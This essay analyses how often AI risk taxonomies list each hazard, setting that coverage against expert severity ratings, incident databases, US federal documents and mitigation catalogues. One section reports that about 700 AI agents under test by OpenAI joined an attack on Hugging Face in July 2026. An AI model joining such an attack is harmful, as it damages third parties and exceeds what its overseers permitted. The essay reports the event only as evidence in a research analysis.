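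PPC Land names fraud and scams as the most common top concern, at 27%, but in the paper that figure belongs to weapons and cyberattacks. The reversed numbering on the project's website may explain the mistake. Anyone who joins the datasets by number instead of by name could likewise give weapons and cyberattacks the coverage of fraud and scams, 37% instead of 60%.

### How precise the ratings are

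The mean severities of the top five hazards range from 3.44 to 3.49. If individual experts' scores for a hazard had a standard deviation of 0.8 points, which is only a guess, the average of 68 experts would have a margin of error of about 0.19, nearly four times the gap between first and fifth place. Another panel could easily rank the top five in a different order, so it is safer to describe the race as "among the most severe" than as "second".

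The team published 95% confidence intervals for the probabilities of catastrophe. It calculated them by bootstrapping, which means drawing many new samples from the experts' answers and measuring how much the average varies between them.

| Subdomain | Probability of catastrophe | 95% interval | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 120 |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 84 |
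| Power centralization | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 80 |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 68 |
| False information | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% | 71 |

All five intervals overlap, but ratings with overlapping intervals can still differ by more than chance would explain. If we treat the ratings of different hazards as independent, the 8.7-point difference between dangerous capabilities and false information has a margin of error of about 6.6 points, so it is probably real. The 4.9-point difference between dangerous capabilities and competitive dynamics has a margin of about 6.8 points, so it may be due to chance.

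The intervals also show how much the experts disagreed. For competitive dynamics, the interval's width implies a standard deviation of about 20 percentage points between individual answers, which is larger than the average. Many experts must have put the chance of catastrophe close to zero, while others put it far above 17%. The intervals are, if anything, too narrow, because experts' answers are not fully independent once they have seen one another's.

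### What noise does to a correlation

Random error in either ranking makes a correlation look weaker than it is. If the errors in the two measures are unrelated, the effect is:

observed r = true r × √(reliability of coverage × reliability of ratings)

Reliability is the share of the variation between hazards that reflects real differences rather than chance. It is 1 for a perfect measure and 0 for pure noise. The formula is meant for ordinary correlations, but it is a fair approximation for rank correlations.

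Coverage is fairly reliable in this sense. Its standard deviation across the 24 hazards is about 16 points, a variance of 252. With about 72 documents, sampling error accounts for roughly 28 of that variance, so the reliability is 1 − 28/252, or 0.89. If borrowing between taxonomies halved the effective number of documents, the reliability would be about 0.78.

The ratings are noisier. Among the five hazards in the table above, the probabilities of catastrophe have a variance of 12.6, and the intervals imply an average error variance of 7.6. Reliability is therefore only 0.40. These five are all near the top, so the full set of 24 probably varies more and has a higher reliability. Suppose it is 0.6, and that the true correlation between coverage and importance is 0.5:

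observed r = 0.5 × √(0.89 × 0.6) = 0.5 × 0.73 = 0.37

That correlation is just too weak to distinguish from chance with 24 hazards. Someone who believes that taxonomy writers choose their hazards sensibly could therefore attribute a low observed correlation to noise. This reply is legitimate but limited. Noise shrinks a correlation without creating one, so if the full ratings produced a value near zero, the formula would give no reason to believe in a strong relationship. The formula also corrects only for random error, not for any influence the taxonomies may have had on the experts.

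Noise also tends to exaggerate the largest gap, an effect that matters more to anyone searching for neglected hazards. In a list of 24, that gap is likely to be one where chance lowered the coverage rank or raised the severity rank. A new set of taxonomies and a new panel would probably still show a positive gap for competitive dynamics, but one smaller than 18.

### Doubts about the panel

The experts partly selected themselves. In the two of four recruitment channels where the team could track responses, 163 of the 826 people invited (20%) completed the survey. Others nominated themselves through a public form. People who are worried about AI are more likely to volunteer, and specialists may be especially worried about their own subject. This could distort the ranking if some groups exaggerated more than others, but not if the whole panel exaggerated by the same amount.

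There is some reason to suspect this for the race. Its 68 specialists ranked it second by severity, but it was not among the five hazards the whole panel chose most often. Overreliance, by contrast, ranked 20th in its specialists' severity ratings but eighth in the whole panel's choices. However, the two questions differed in what they asked as well as in who answered them. An expert asked for three worries may name final harms, such as cyberattacks, and leave out the competition that makes them more likely. The Delphi team offers two other explanations: people may notice hazards outside their own field more, or experts may care about things the severity scale misses. Researchers could use the open data to test the first by comparing how often specialists and non-specialists chose each hazard.

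Some panel members also wrote taxonomies in the Repository. The study's author list, which includes many of the panel, names Rokas Gipiškis, lead author on one of the broadest taxonomies, and three people from Concordia AI, which co-wrote another. A person who listed a hazard in a taxonomy may well rate it highly later. This overlap would cast doubt on a high correlation between coverage and ratings. It is much less of a problem for a gap between them, since shared authors should make the two agree more, so it cannot explain why the race has high severity and low coverage.

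The severity scale favours some hazards. The panel gave false information, which covers errors that AI systems spread by accident, a 12.8% chance of catastrophe within five years. The figure is probably this high because level 5 includes a global breakdown of truth and trust. Experts rated each hazard by the highest level that any kind of harm reached, so a hazard could score as catastrophic without killing anyone. The team concedes that the ten kinds of harm may not be equivalent at each level, and suggests that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million. Power centralization could be ranked too low for this reason. The team also warns that experts may find it easier to picture a security disaster than a slow economic change.

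The scale hardly works for AI welfare. The team told experts to use the column on human and civil rights and adjust it for AI systems, and several experts explained that their ratings reflected confusion about the question. The team left AI welfare out of its charts and warned readers not to read the low ratings as a judgement that the hazard is unimportant. The Delphi study therefore gives no usable evidence about whether AI welfare, the hazard with the lowest coverage, is overlooked or rightly left out.

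### Forecasters' estimates

Experts on a danger often think disaster more likely than good forecasters do. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* acknowledges this, and describes its panel as specialists in AI risk without a record of accurate predictions. The panel's estimates give some reason for doubt. If 18 hazards each had an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, the chance of at least one AI catastrophe by then would be 85% (1 − 0.9^18). The team warns against this calculation because it never asked the experts about the hazards jointly, and the hazards are probably correlated. But such a high total suggests that the experts counted the same disasters under several hazards or were too pessimistic, and quite possibly both.

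The obvious comparison is with the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which forecasters and subject experts estimated the chances of global disasters. Karger and colleagues published its results in 2023 and a further analysis in 2025. The Delphi team reports that estimates from such tournaments put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at between 0.01% and 0.35%, far below any of the panel's 24 figures. But Karger and colleagues counted only disasters with around 800 million deaths, whereas the Delphi study required one million deaths, $100 billion in losses, or a comparable harm to society. A disaster 800 times as deadly should be much less likely, so the difference does not measure exaggeration by the panel.

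The Delphi team also says its results agree with forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude", and cites a Metaculus question about whether AI will cause 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in losses. This is modest support, because the question's thresholds again differ from the study's, and even estimates of 3% and 25% are within an order of magnitude of each other.

Only the order of the hazards matters when comparing the panel's ratings with coverage. If the true probabilities were all a tenth of the panel's estimates, every rank and every gap between ranks would stay the same. The order could change if the panel exaggerated some probabilities more than others, which is most likely for hazards without a track record. The team found more disagreement about AI welfare, AI systems with their own goals, dangerous capabilities and power centralization than about hazards such as cybercrime,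 for which past cases provide some guide. Two of the four more disputed hazards are among the five that the panel rated most severe.

Forecasters cannot easily settle how the hazards rank, because most earlier surveys asked about AI as a whole. The Delphi team found few that systematically compared different AI hazards. A useful next step would be to give forecasters with good records the same 24 definitions and scale. If they also placed the race near the top, the objection that the Delphi specialists exaggerate would be much weaker.

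## Comparing coverage with incident reports

Incident databases provide a second check on coverage because they record harm that has already happened, whereas expert ratings are opinions about harm that may happen. But the counts in these databases also depend on which events people notice and write about, and how they categorize them.

### Who collects and who classifies

Anyone can submit a report to the AI Incident Database (AIID). Volunteer editors review the submissions, most of them news articles, and group those about the same event into one incident. In March 2026 the database held 5,499 reports of 1,366 incidents, or about four reports per incident, according to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). The site publishes several classifications of these incidents. People classified incidents using a harm taxonomy from Georgetown University's Center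 for Security and Emerging Technology, while software classified them using the Repository's categories.

The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to classify incidents collected by the AIID, 1,600 of them according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*. According to *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025), the model first summarises the reports, lists the harms and chooses a domain and subdomain. In a separate request, it rates the severity of each type of harm, such as physical injury or financial loss. This request includes only the list of harms, because Mylius found that commentary in the original articles led to misclassifications.

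His spot checks suggested that the model's severity rating differed from a human's by one or two points for about 20% of incidents. The MIT AI Risk Initiative now says the tool agrees with expert consensus about as well as two independent experts agree with each other, but it has not yet published the full validation.

Agreement between people is a modest standard here. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. For incidents judged on a question about injuries from self-driving vehicles, it reports an average kappa of 0.56 between pairs of people and 0.69 between the model and a person. Each average comes from only a few pairs.

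The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that relies much more on automation. Software gathers news reports and groups them into events. The monitor includes both incidents, in which harm occurred, and hazards, which the OECD defines as events that could plausibly lead to harm. For example, the OECD's entry *Risks of Autonomous AI Agent Interactions and Governance Challenges* (2026), which has an AI-written summary, covers research on AI agents that interact. The monitor labels it a hazard because the research describes harm that could follow. Other organisations leave out unrealised harm, as *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) notes, so raw totals from different databases are not comparable.

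In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) combined two hand-curated collections, the AIID and AIAAIC, with the OECD monitor to make them more comparable. They removed OECD reports in which no harm had occurred and merged duplicates, which left 9,001 incidents from January 2016 to September 2026. Of these, 2,872 came from the curated collections and 6,129 from the OECD monitor. They used the combined data to study companies' financial filings, so most of the published counts by subdomain still come from the AIID alone.

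### Incident shares beside coverage

The most recent full count by domain is from 10 June 2026, when the tracker had 1,498 incidents. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) gives the figures below. The last column sums the rounded entry shares from version 4 of the Repository, so it could be off by a percentage point or two.

| Domain | Incidents | Share of incidents | Entry share |
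|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious actors and misuse | 567 | 38% | 16% |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | 314 | 21% | 26% |
| Discrimination and toxicity | 243 | 16% | 15% |
| Misinformation | 196 | 13% | 4% |
| Privacy and security | 112 | 7% | 12% |
| Human-computer interaction | 42 | 3% | 7% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | 24 | 2% | 19% |

Socioeconomic and environmental harm has the highest coverage of any domain (76% in version 3) but the fewest incidents. Misinformation has the lowest coverage (46%) and about eight times as many incidents.

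Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, similarly compared an earlier edition of the Repository with 869 AIID incidents. Socioeconomic and environmental harm accounted for 18% of entries and 4% of incidents, misinformation for 6% and 13%, and malicious use for 17% and 22%. Rao and colleagues conclude that researchers overlook malicious use and misinformation. The evidence that they overlook malicious use is weak, because a gap of five percentage points could easily come from how finely authors divide their lists. Fraud, the largest part of malicious use, is also hard to call overlooked, because 37% of taxonomies list it, slightly more than list the average hazard.

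Coverage is easier to compare by subdomain. The AIID's website gives counts for the five largest subdomains, from an older set of 988 incidents. It also gives totals for five domains, so some of the missing subdomain counts can be found by subtraction. For example, the misuse domain has 283 incidents, including 193 for fraud and 84 for disinformation and surveillance, which leaves only six for cyberattacks and weapons.

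| Subdomain | Coverage | Incidents | Share of incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lack of capability or robustness | 56% | 253 | 26% |
| Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | 37% | 193 | 20% |
| Unfair discrimination | 63% | 115 | 12% |
| False or misleading information | 37% | 105 | 11% |
| Disinformation, surveillance and influence | 51% | 84 | 9% |
| Toxic content; unequal performance | 33%; 16% | 104 together | 11% |
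| Compromise of privacy; security vulnerabilities | 56%; 34% | 76 together | 8% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 60% | 6 | 0.6% |
| Pollution of information ecosystem | 16% | 4 | 0.4% |
| Conflicting goals; dangerous capabilities; lack of transparency; AI welfare | 49%; 26%; 30%; 3% | 8 together | 0.8% |
| The eight subdomains of human-computer interaction and socioeconomic harm | 21–44% | At most 40 together | 4% |

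Fraud has the most incidents for its coverage, ranking second by incidents and joint tenth by coverage. The category is broad, covering plagiarism and fake sexual images as well as scams. Fraud's share of incidents has grown since this count. A later snapshot of the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* classified 329 incidents as fraud, about 27% of the total. It also attributed 57% of the incidents from 2025 to malicious actors.

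Unequal performance is the best example of a hazard with many incidents but very low coverage. Toxic content is not among the five largest subdomains, so it has at most 84 incidents, which leaves at least 20 for unequal performance. That is more than three times as many as cyberattacks and weapons. Unequal performance has only 16% coverage, but much of this gap may come from treating it as separate from unfair discrimination.

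Cyberattacks and weapons are the clearest case of high coverage and few incidents, ranking second by coverage with six incidents. AI systems that pursue their own goals appear in 49% of taxonomies but account for at most eight incidents. Inequality, concentrated power and environmental harm also have above-average coverage, but the whole domain that contains them never had more than three incidents in a year from 2015 to 2025, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker*. Competitive dynamics, the race between AI developers, is in the same domain and ranks low by both coverage and incidents.

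The AIID uses the Repository's categories, so coverage and incident counts can be compared by rank for 23 of the 24 subdomains. Multi-agent risks are missing because the classification is older than that subdomain. The first five ranks by incidents are known, and privacy, toxic content and unequal performance probably take the next three. Rao and colleagues attributed 7% of incidents to compromised privacy and only 1% to security vulnerabilities. The other 15 subdomains could be in almost any order. The rank correlation between coverage and incidents is therefore between −0.05 and 0.75, with an average of 0.35 over all possible orders.

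The same kind of average was −0.01 for experts' severity ratings, so coverage may follow incident reports more closely than it follows those ratings. The five subdomains with the most incidents have average coverage of 49%, compared with 35% for all hazards. But a correlation of 0.35 among 23 hazards could be due to chance, and an exact figure would require the full counts.

Michaels, Saeri and Slattery (2026), in *Introducing the AI Risk Navigator*, describe a website that shows the Repository's risks beside incidents, partly so that researchers can find domains with many listings and few incidents. They warn that comparisons between the datasets are limited because each incident has only one domain, although many incidents involve several.

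### What gets into the record

Incident databases usually record a harm only after it has been in the news, and newspapers don't cover causes of death in proportion to how many people each one kills. A scam that uses a celebrity's cloned voice makes a good story, but a benefits office whose software wrongly rejects 3% of applications may never make the news, especially if the applicants don't know that software made the decision.

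The databases also favour events with a date and an identifiable victim. *RiskNet* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026), which describes a collection drawn from hundreds of millions of news articles, classifies an article as an incident report only if it identifies a main actor, a type of incident, an AI system, and a time or place. Expert commentary, policy analysis and ethical debate go into a separate category. This rule is sensible, because without such details nobody could tell whether two articles describe the same event, but it also excludes from the incident reports most of what journalists write about power gradually moving to a few companies.

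Classification can further reduce the count of slow harms. Rao and colleagues' model classified 4% of 869 incidents, or about 35, as socioeconomic and environmental harm. The tracker later classified only 24 of 1,498 incidents that way. The two studies used different models and instructions, so the count for a hazard can fall even as the total number of incidents grows.

The race between developers poses a more basic difficulty because it has no date and no direct victims. If it leads a company to release a faulty chatbot that gives someone dangerous advice, a classifier will probably file the incident under faulty systems or toxic content. Articles about the incident are unlikely to include proof that the company would have tested the chatbot for longer without a rival. The race could therefore contribute to hundreds of incidents while almost none are classified under it. The same is true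 of governance failure, which makes other harms more likely but rarely injures anyone directly.

### One event or many

Database editors must also decide whether to count related events as one incident or several. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024), which draws on seven years of editing, describes some patterns of incidents as structurally ambiguous. If a facial recognition system leads police to arrest three innocent people in different cities, an editor could record one incident for the faulty system or three for the wrongful arrests.

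Automatic grouping can count one event several times. A large story may produce dozens of articles, followed by a lawsuit, an investigation and a settlement. If the software treats the settlement as a new event, the count rises even though nobody else has been harmed. Allmendinger and colleagues avoid this by counting an episode and its later lawsuits and investigations as one event.

The opposite error is to count a whole class of harm once. Allmendinger and colleagues count two events from November 2024 as one incident each. In one, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die. In the other, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60–80%, threatening their income and press freedom.

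Weapons may be the most extreme example. In *A Global Perspective on AI Incident Management*, Thompson quotes an expert who thought AI-enhanced drones had already caused between 1,000 and 100,000 additional casualties in the war between Russia and Ukraine. This is one person's estimate, and its range is very wide. But if even the lower figure is right, six incidents are a poor measure of the harm from cyberattacks and weapons. The low incident count is therefore weak evidence that taxonomies list that subdomain too often.

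### Unreported incidents

Thompson also states that most incidents of harm from AI go unreported, but he doesn't estimate what share. To estimate it directly, researchers would need an independent way to find harm, such as surveying a random sample of people or auditing one company's complaints. They could then check how many of those cases the databases contain.

Allmendinger and colleagues' data provide two partial measures of how many incidents go unrecorded or unreported. The AIID and AIAAIC, both curated collections, together contained 32% of the 9,001 incidents that appeared in at least one of the three databases, so they had missed at least two thirds. The second measure covers 1,901 incidents involving companies that had filed reports with the US Securities and Exchange Commission both before and after the event. The companies themselves reported fewer than 2% of these incidents.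 The public would therefore learn little from companies' filings alone, but this figure doesn't show how many incidents journalists also missed.

A common way to estimate the missing cases uses the overlap between two lists. For example, if database A has 1,000 incidents, database B has 600, and 300 are in both, then A contains half of B's incidents. If the two databases find incidents independently, A should also contain about half of all incidents:

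(1,000 × 600) ÷ 300 = 2,000

AI databases are not independent, because they rely on much the same news. An incident in one is therefore more likely to be in the other, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. The method also cannot estimate the number of harms that neither database could ever record.

Under-reporting would matter less for a ranking if databases missed the same share of incidents for every hazard. If they catch one fraud in 100 but one environmental harm in 1,000, equal counts would mean there were ten times as many environmental harms as frauds. Aviation has dealt with under-reporting for longer. NASA's voluntary system for reporting aviation safety problems combines several reports of the same event, but NASA states that the reports still cannot be used to estimate total frequency or a stable trend, according to *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026).

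New laws may improve incident data without making it public. Allmendinger and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to market surveillance authorities, but not to the public.

### When a few events do most of the harm

Even a complete count of events would not be a sum of harm. The invented record below shows how far the two can differ.

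| Loss per incident | Fraud incidents | System failures |
|---|---|---|
| €10,000 | 270 | 90 |
| €1 million | 28 | 9 |
| €100 million | 2 | 0 |
| €10 billion | 0 | 1 |
| **Number of incidents** | **300** | **100** |
| **Total loss** | **€231 million** | **€10.01 billion** |

Fraud accounts for three times as many incidents as system failures, but system failures caused 43 times as much damage, almost all of it in a single event. Just before that event, recorded losses were €9.9 million from system failures and 23 times as much from fraud. A researcher comparing the two then would have concluded from accurate records that fraud was the larger problem, and the next incident would have overturned that conclusion.

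Statisticians call such distributions heavy-tailed, meaning that very large events are rare but still have a large effect on the average. A short record will usually contain none of the largest events, so its average loss will usually be too low. In one standard model, the largest 20% of events do 80% of the harm, and the largest 1% do about 53%. A record of 50 events has a 61% chance of containing none from that 1%.

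The tracker's severity ratings suggest a similar pattern for financial losses. Giudici and colleagues report that 1,166 of the 1,498 incidents had a rating of 1 for direct financial harm, and only ten had the highest rating, 5. If each step up the scale means a loss 100 times as large, those ten incidents, fewer than 1% of the total, would account for about 76% of the losses even if all of the remaining 322 incidents had a rating of 4, which is very unlikely.

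That makes the result depend on ten ratings by a language model. An incident rated 5 that should be rated 3 would add 10,000 times its true loss. According to Thompson's slides, the Delphi team adapted its severity scale partly from Mylius's, and level 5 on the Delphi scale starts at $100 billion. If the tracker's highest level is anywhere near that, ten such losses are too many to be plausible, which is another reason to check each of the ten individually.

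Giudici and colleagues also calculate how unevenly incidents are distributed across the five severity levels, counting direct, indirect and inferred harm. Environmental harm ranks first on this index, at 0.461, because nearly all incidents have the same low environmental rating. If every incident had exactly the same rating, the index would be 0.462. Environmental harm ranks last on their measure of direct severity. Giudici and colleagues warn that the index does not measure severity, but they also suggest using it to choose categories for closer examination. That would direct attention to environmental harm, a category in which the database records almost no serious harm.

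A better comparison with coverage would add up estimated losses and show the total with and without the largest few incidents.

### The rule of three

Some hazards have no recorded catastrophe. An empty record can still put a limit on how probable one is. By the rule of three, if an event has not happened in n independent trials, the 95% upper bound on its probability per trial is about 3/n.

The rule follows from the probability of seeing nothing. If the event has probability p in each trial, the chance that it never happens in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

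- (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05
- n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3
- for small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n

No AI incident from 2016 to 2025 killed a million people. If each of those ten years counts as one trial, the rule gives an upper bound of 30% on the annual probability of such a disaster. The rule is only a rough approximation for so few trials, and the exact bound is 26%. Even if the probability had been 26% every year, there would have been a 5% chance of ten years without such a disaster. Ruling out a probability of 1% a year would take about 300 years without one.

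The Delphi panel's highest estimate was a 21.5% chance that dangerous capabilities would cause a catastrophe within five years, or about 4.7% a year. Ruling out that estimate at the 95% level would take about 62 years without a catastrophe as the panel defined it, so ten years without one cannot show that the experts were too pessimistic.

The calculation also assumes that the probability stays the same from year to year. AI systems in 2016 could do far less than today's, so most of those ten years are weak evidence about current systems. If only the last two years are comparable, the exact upper bound is 78% a year.

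Counting uses instead of years does not show that future disasters are unlikely, even though people use AI systems millions of times a day without one, because a tiny probability per use can still produce many events over a large number of future uses. If an event has not occurred in 1 million uses, its probability could still be 3 in a million per use, which would mean about 300 events in the next 100 million uses. The uses are also not independent if they all involve the same model with the same hidden fault.

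Incomplete records weaken the bound further. If a database records only a fraction r of the events, the upper bound becomes about 3/(n × r). With 100 trials and half of the events recorded, the bound rises from 3% to 6%. For catastrophes, r is probably close to 1, because a million deaths would be hard to miss. However, investigators might not realise that AI was involved.

A lack of reported incidents is much better evidence about frequent harms than about rare ones. If a scam is said to happen every week and a reliable reporting system finds no cases in a year, the claim is probably wrong. For a rare catastrophe, the absence of incidents is almost no reason to think that taxonomies list it too often.

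### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to an August report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Multi-agent risks had 5% coverage in version 3 of the Repository and 7% in version 4, the latest version at the time of the attack.

The attack shows that harm involving many interacting agents can happen outside a simulation, so taxonomies can no longer leave out the hazard as purely hypothetical. Before July, the OECD's monitor recorded research on interacting agents as a hazard because the harm was only plausible.

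One event is much weaker evidence of frequency. If such attacks occur at random at a constant average rate, and one is seen in a given period, the 95% interval for that rate runs from one attack in 40 such periods to between five and six in each period. Even that range overstates the evidence for anyone who started looking because of the attack, since several of the 24 hazards have low coverage and a dramatic event will eventually involve one of them. A fairer test would be to choose the hazards and the period in advance, then count events for all of them, including widely listed ones.

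Many taxonomies that omit multi-agent risks list cyberattacks or AI systems that pursue their own goals, and a reader could reasonably put this attack under either. The attack therefore doesn't show that those taxonomies were wrong about what could happen. The classification on the AIID's website has no category for multi-agent risks, so the attack would have to go under one of these other categories there. The 700 agents would also count as one incident, the same as a single phone call with a cloned voice.

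New taxonomies will probably include multi-agent risks more often after such a widely reported event. If coverage rises in the Repository's next version, the attack may have caused part of the increase, so it would be a mistake to count the attack and the increase as separate evidence that the hazard is important.

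## From a coverage gap to a finding of neglect

A hazard can appear in few taxonomies and be rated important by experts without being neglected. Anyone who claims neglect also needs evidence of how much effort already goes into addressing the hazard, and some reason to think that more effort would help.

Money and staff time are the most direct measures of effort. To produce a table for AI like the NIH's spending by disease, funders, companies and regulators would have to divide their budgets among the 24 subdomains, and many of the divisions would be arbitrary. For example, a team that tests whether a model could help someone build a weapon is working on both dangerous capabilities and weapons. Laws, policies and catalogues of safety measures are easier to count, but they show less directly what people do.

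### Laws and policies

Mylius, Slattery and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, used a language model to classify over 950 documents from AGORA, an archive of AI laws, standards and policies. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) owns the archive and worked with MIT on the study. The team chose the model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, after comparing five models with six human reviewers on six documents. According to CSET, the documents most often covered governance failure, security vulnerabilities in AI systems, and lack of transparency. They least often covered AI welfare, multi-agent risks, and the economic and cultural devaluation of human effort.

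AI welfare and multi-agent risks are rare in both laws and taxonomies, but the most common hazards differ between the two. The MIT AI Risk Initiative suggests that the pattern in laws may reflect how mature a topic is in policy debate, whether technical or legal frameworks exist for it, and how directly it fits concepts that regulators already use. Privacy and security fit those concepts well. Its *AI Governance Map* adds that the rarest hazards may get little attention anywhere, in which case lawmakers would not be unusual in overlooking them. These explanations are plausible, but nobody has tested them against each other.

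A later study, *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026), gives full counts for the United States. It applies the same classifications to 684 federal documents with major activity between January 2020 and 20 January 2026. It records whether each document mentions a hazard and whether the document also sets out detailed measures, typically in at least a paragraph. The table compares the results for ten of the 24 subdomains with their coverage in version 4 of the Repository.

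| Subdomain | Coverage in taxonomies | Federal documents that mention it | Federal documents with detailed measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI system security vulnerabilities | 34% | 332 (49%) | 73 |
| Governance failure | 27% | 267 (39%) | 107 |
| Lack of capability or robustness | 56% | 261 (38%) | 71 |
| Competitive dynamics | 21% | 251 (37%) | 41 |
| Unfair discrimination | 63% | 87 (13%) | 37 |
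| Unequal performance across groups | 16% | 84 (12%) | 32 |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 49% | 38 (6%) | 10 |
| Power centralization | 41% | 21 (3%) | 1 |
| Multi-agent risks | 7% | 9 (1%) | 1 |
| AI welfare and rights | 3% | 0 | 0 |

Across all 24 subdomains, the rank correlation between coverage in taxonomies and mentions in federal documents is 0.22. Without AI welfare and multi-agent risks, which rank last on both measures, it is about zero, so for the other 22 hazards, the number of taxonomies that list a hazard doesn't help predict how many federal documents mention it. The descriptions of fraud and cyberattacks seem to be swapped in Hung and colleagues' appendix, so those two counts could be reversed, but correcting for this changes the correlation by no more than 0.03.

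Federal documents are an imperfect record of effort too. Many are bills that never became law. In the larger archive, the MIT AI Risk Initiative found that only 43% of the documents it classed as binding law had been enacted, while 46% were defunct. Each document also counts once, so a section of an enacted flood-forecasting act counts as much as a major executive order. That section is about a research fellowship in hydrology and mentions machine learning as a possible research priority.

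The archive also omits most laws that apply to AI but don't mention it. Experts in the Delphi study gave finance and insurance the highest possible median vulnerability score for 17 of the 24 hazards, yet in every risk domain, fewer than 30% of the federal documents mention that sector. Hung and colleagues point out that finance is already heavily regulated. Laws against fraud, for example, also cover fraud committed with a synthetic voice.

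The language model also makes errors. The MIT AI Risk Initiative warns that the model tends to find coverage that isn't there when a document contains general language about governance, and the *AI Governance Map* says that this makes the high figure for governance failure unusable. Overcounting makes a high count doubtful but a count near zero more believable, so the zero for AI welfare is probably close to the truth.

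### Catalogues of safety measures

A mitigation is an action that makes a risk less likely or less harmful. *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues, 2025) sorts 831 mitigations from 13 documents into 23 subcategories. Testing and auditing has 127 and risk management has 125. Model alignment, meaning technical methods for making a system follow human values and intentions, has nine, while conflict-of-interest protections and staged deployment have eight each. Two government documents, one American and one British, supplied 373 of the 831, so the totals depend heavily on how finely those two documents divide their advice.

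Saeri and colleagues leave open whether the rare mitigations are "merely uncommonly mentioned or in fact neglected". Alignment is a good reason for their caution. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (2025), an earlier summary of the work, singles out alignment as rarely mentioned despite its fundamental importance. But *When AI Fails, What Works?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) reports wide adoption of reinforcement learning from human feedback, an alignment technique in which people rate a model's answers and developers train the model to give answers like those rated highly. Alignment's count of nine mentions does not show how widely this technique is used.

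The catalogue is also hard to compare with the coverage table, because it groups mitigations by what organisations do, and four of the 13 documents do not link their mitigations to particular risks. It favours actions that an outsider could observe, and the MIT AI Risk Initiative says this approach tends to miss helpful conditions such as "defusing competitive pressure". The race between developers therefore has no category of its own, although other categories include measures that could restrain a developer in a race. For example, eleven of the 13 documents include what Saeri and colleagues call safety decision frameworks, which are commitments that limit when a company may develop or release a more capable model.

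Popchanovska and colleagues studied responses to actual failures, extracting actions from 6,893 of 9,705 news articles about AI incidents. About 40% of the labels they assigned were for types of response missing from Saeri and colleagues' scheme, such as legal enforcement and restrictions on a system. Another new type was "Avoidance & Denial", which counts a company's denial of responsibility as a response even though denial doesn't make another incident less likely.

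### The value of added effort

Even exact spending figures would not settle whether a hazard is neglected, because €1 million could be far too little for one hazard and too much for another. Around 2013, Holden Karnofsky developed a framework for such comparisons at GiveWell Labs, a project that later became the funder Open Philanthropy. Owen Cotton-Barratt developed a quantitative version in late 2014 for 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives careers advice. It expresses the value of added effort as a product of three ratios:

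- importance = good done ÷ percentage of the problem solved
- tractability = percentage of the problem solved ÷ percentage increase in resources
- neglectedness = percentage increase in resources ÷ extra euro

The percentages cancel when one multiplies the ratios, which leaves the good done per extra euro. The same formula works for extra people.

Suppose that solving a problem completely would prevent €1 billion of harm, so each percentage point is worth €10 million. A 1% increase in resources would solve 0.05% of the problem. People currently spend €2 million on it, so one extra euro is an increase of 0.00005%:

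€10,000,000 × 0.05 × 0.00005 = €25

If people already spent €200 million and the other two ratios stayed the same, the extra euro would prevent only €0.25 of harm. The problem would be equally important in both cases, but the extra euro would be well spent only in the first.

"Neglectedness" in this formula depends only on how little people spend on a problem now, so it can be high even for a problem that no amount of money would solve. The subsidence that the family in the old house could do nothing about would score very high. *Importance, Neglectedness, Tractability (Effective Altruism Definitions Sequence)* uses the word in yet another sense, to mean how much good one more person working on the problem would do, which is close to the formula's whole product. Readers who compare claims of neglect should check which meaning each claim uses.

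The formula also fails when current spending is zero, because any increase from zero is infinite in percentage terms. It is then simpler to estimate the benefit per euro directly, as with the family's pipe insulation.

### Objections to the framework

Some critics would always estimate the benefit directly. They argue that the middle terms are unnecessary if they cancel, and that current spending is only one of many things that affect how much an extra euro achieves. Founders Pledge, which advises donors, treats neglectedness this way, as one input to tractability. Defenders reply that the separate parts are easier to estimate. Someone with no idea what an extra euro would do about unsafe AI may still have a rough view of how good it would be to solve the problem, how much of it doubling the resources would solve, and how much people spend on it now.

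A more serious worry is that people may put little effort into a problem because they have looked at it and found nothing useful to do. Low spending would then indicate low tractability, and a funder who treated it as an advantage would favour hopeless problems. One answer is that tractability usually varies less than spending does. If each doubling of resources solves the same share of a problem, then a problem that one doubling would solve has a tractability of 100% per doubling. One that needs a million times the present resources takes about 20 doublings, at 5% each, so it is only 20 times less tractable. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* similarly argues that someone who thinks one problem is 100 times more tractable than another must believe that it is unusually easy, that returns are far from this pattern, or that nobody has a feasible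 plan for the other problem. The last of these is a real possibility for a new hazard, so this answer is weaker than it looks.

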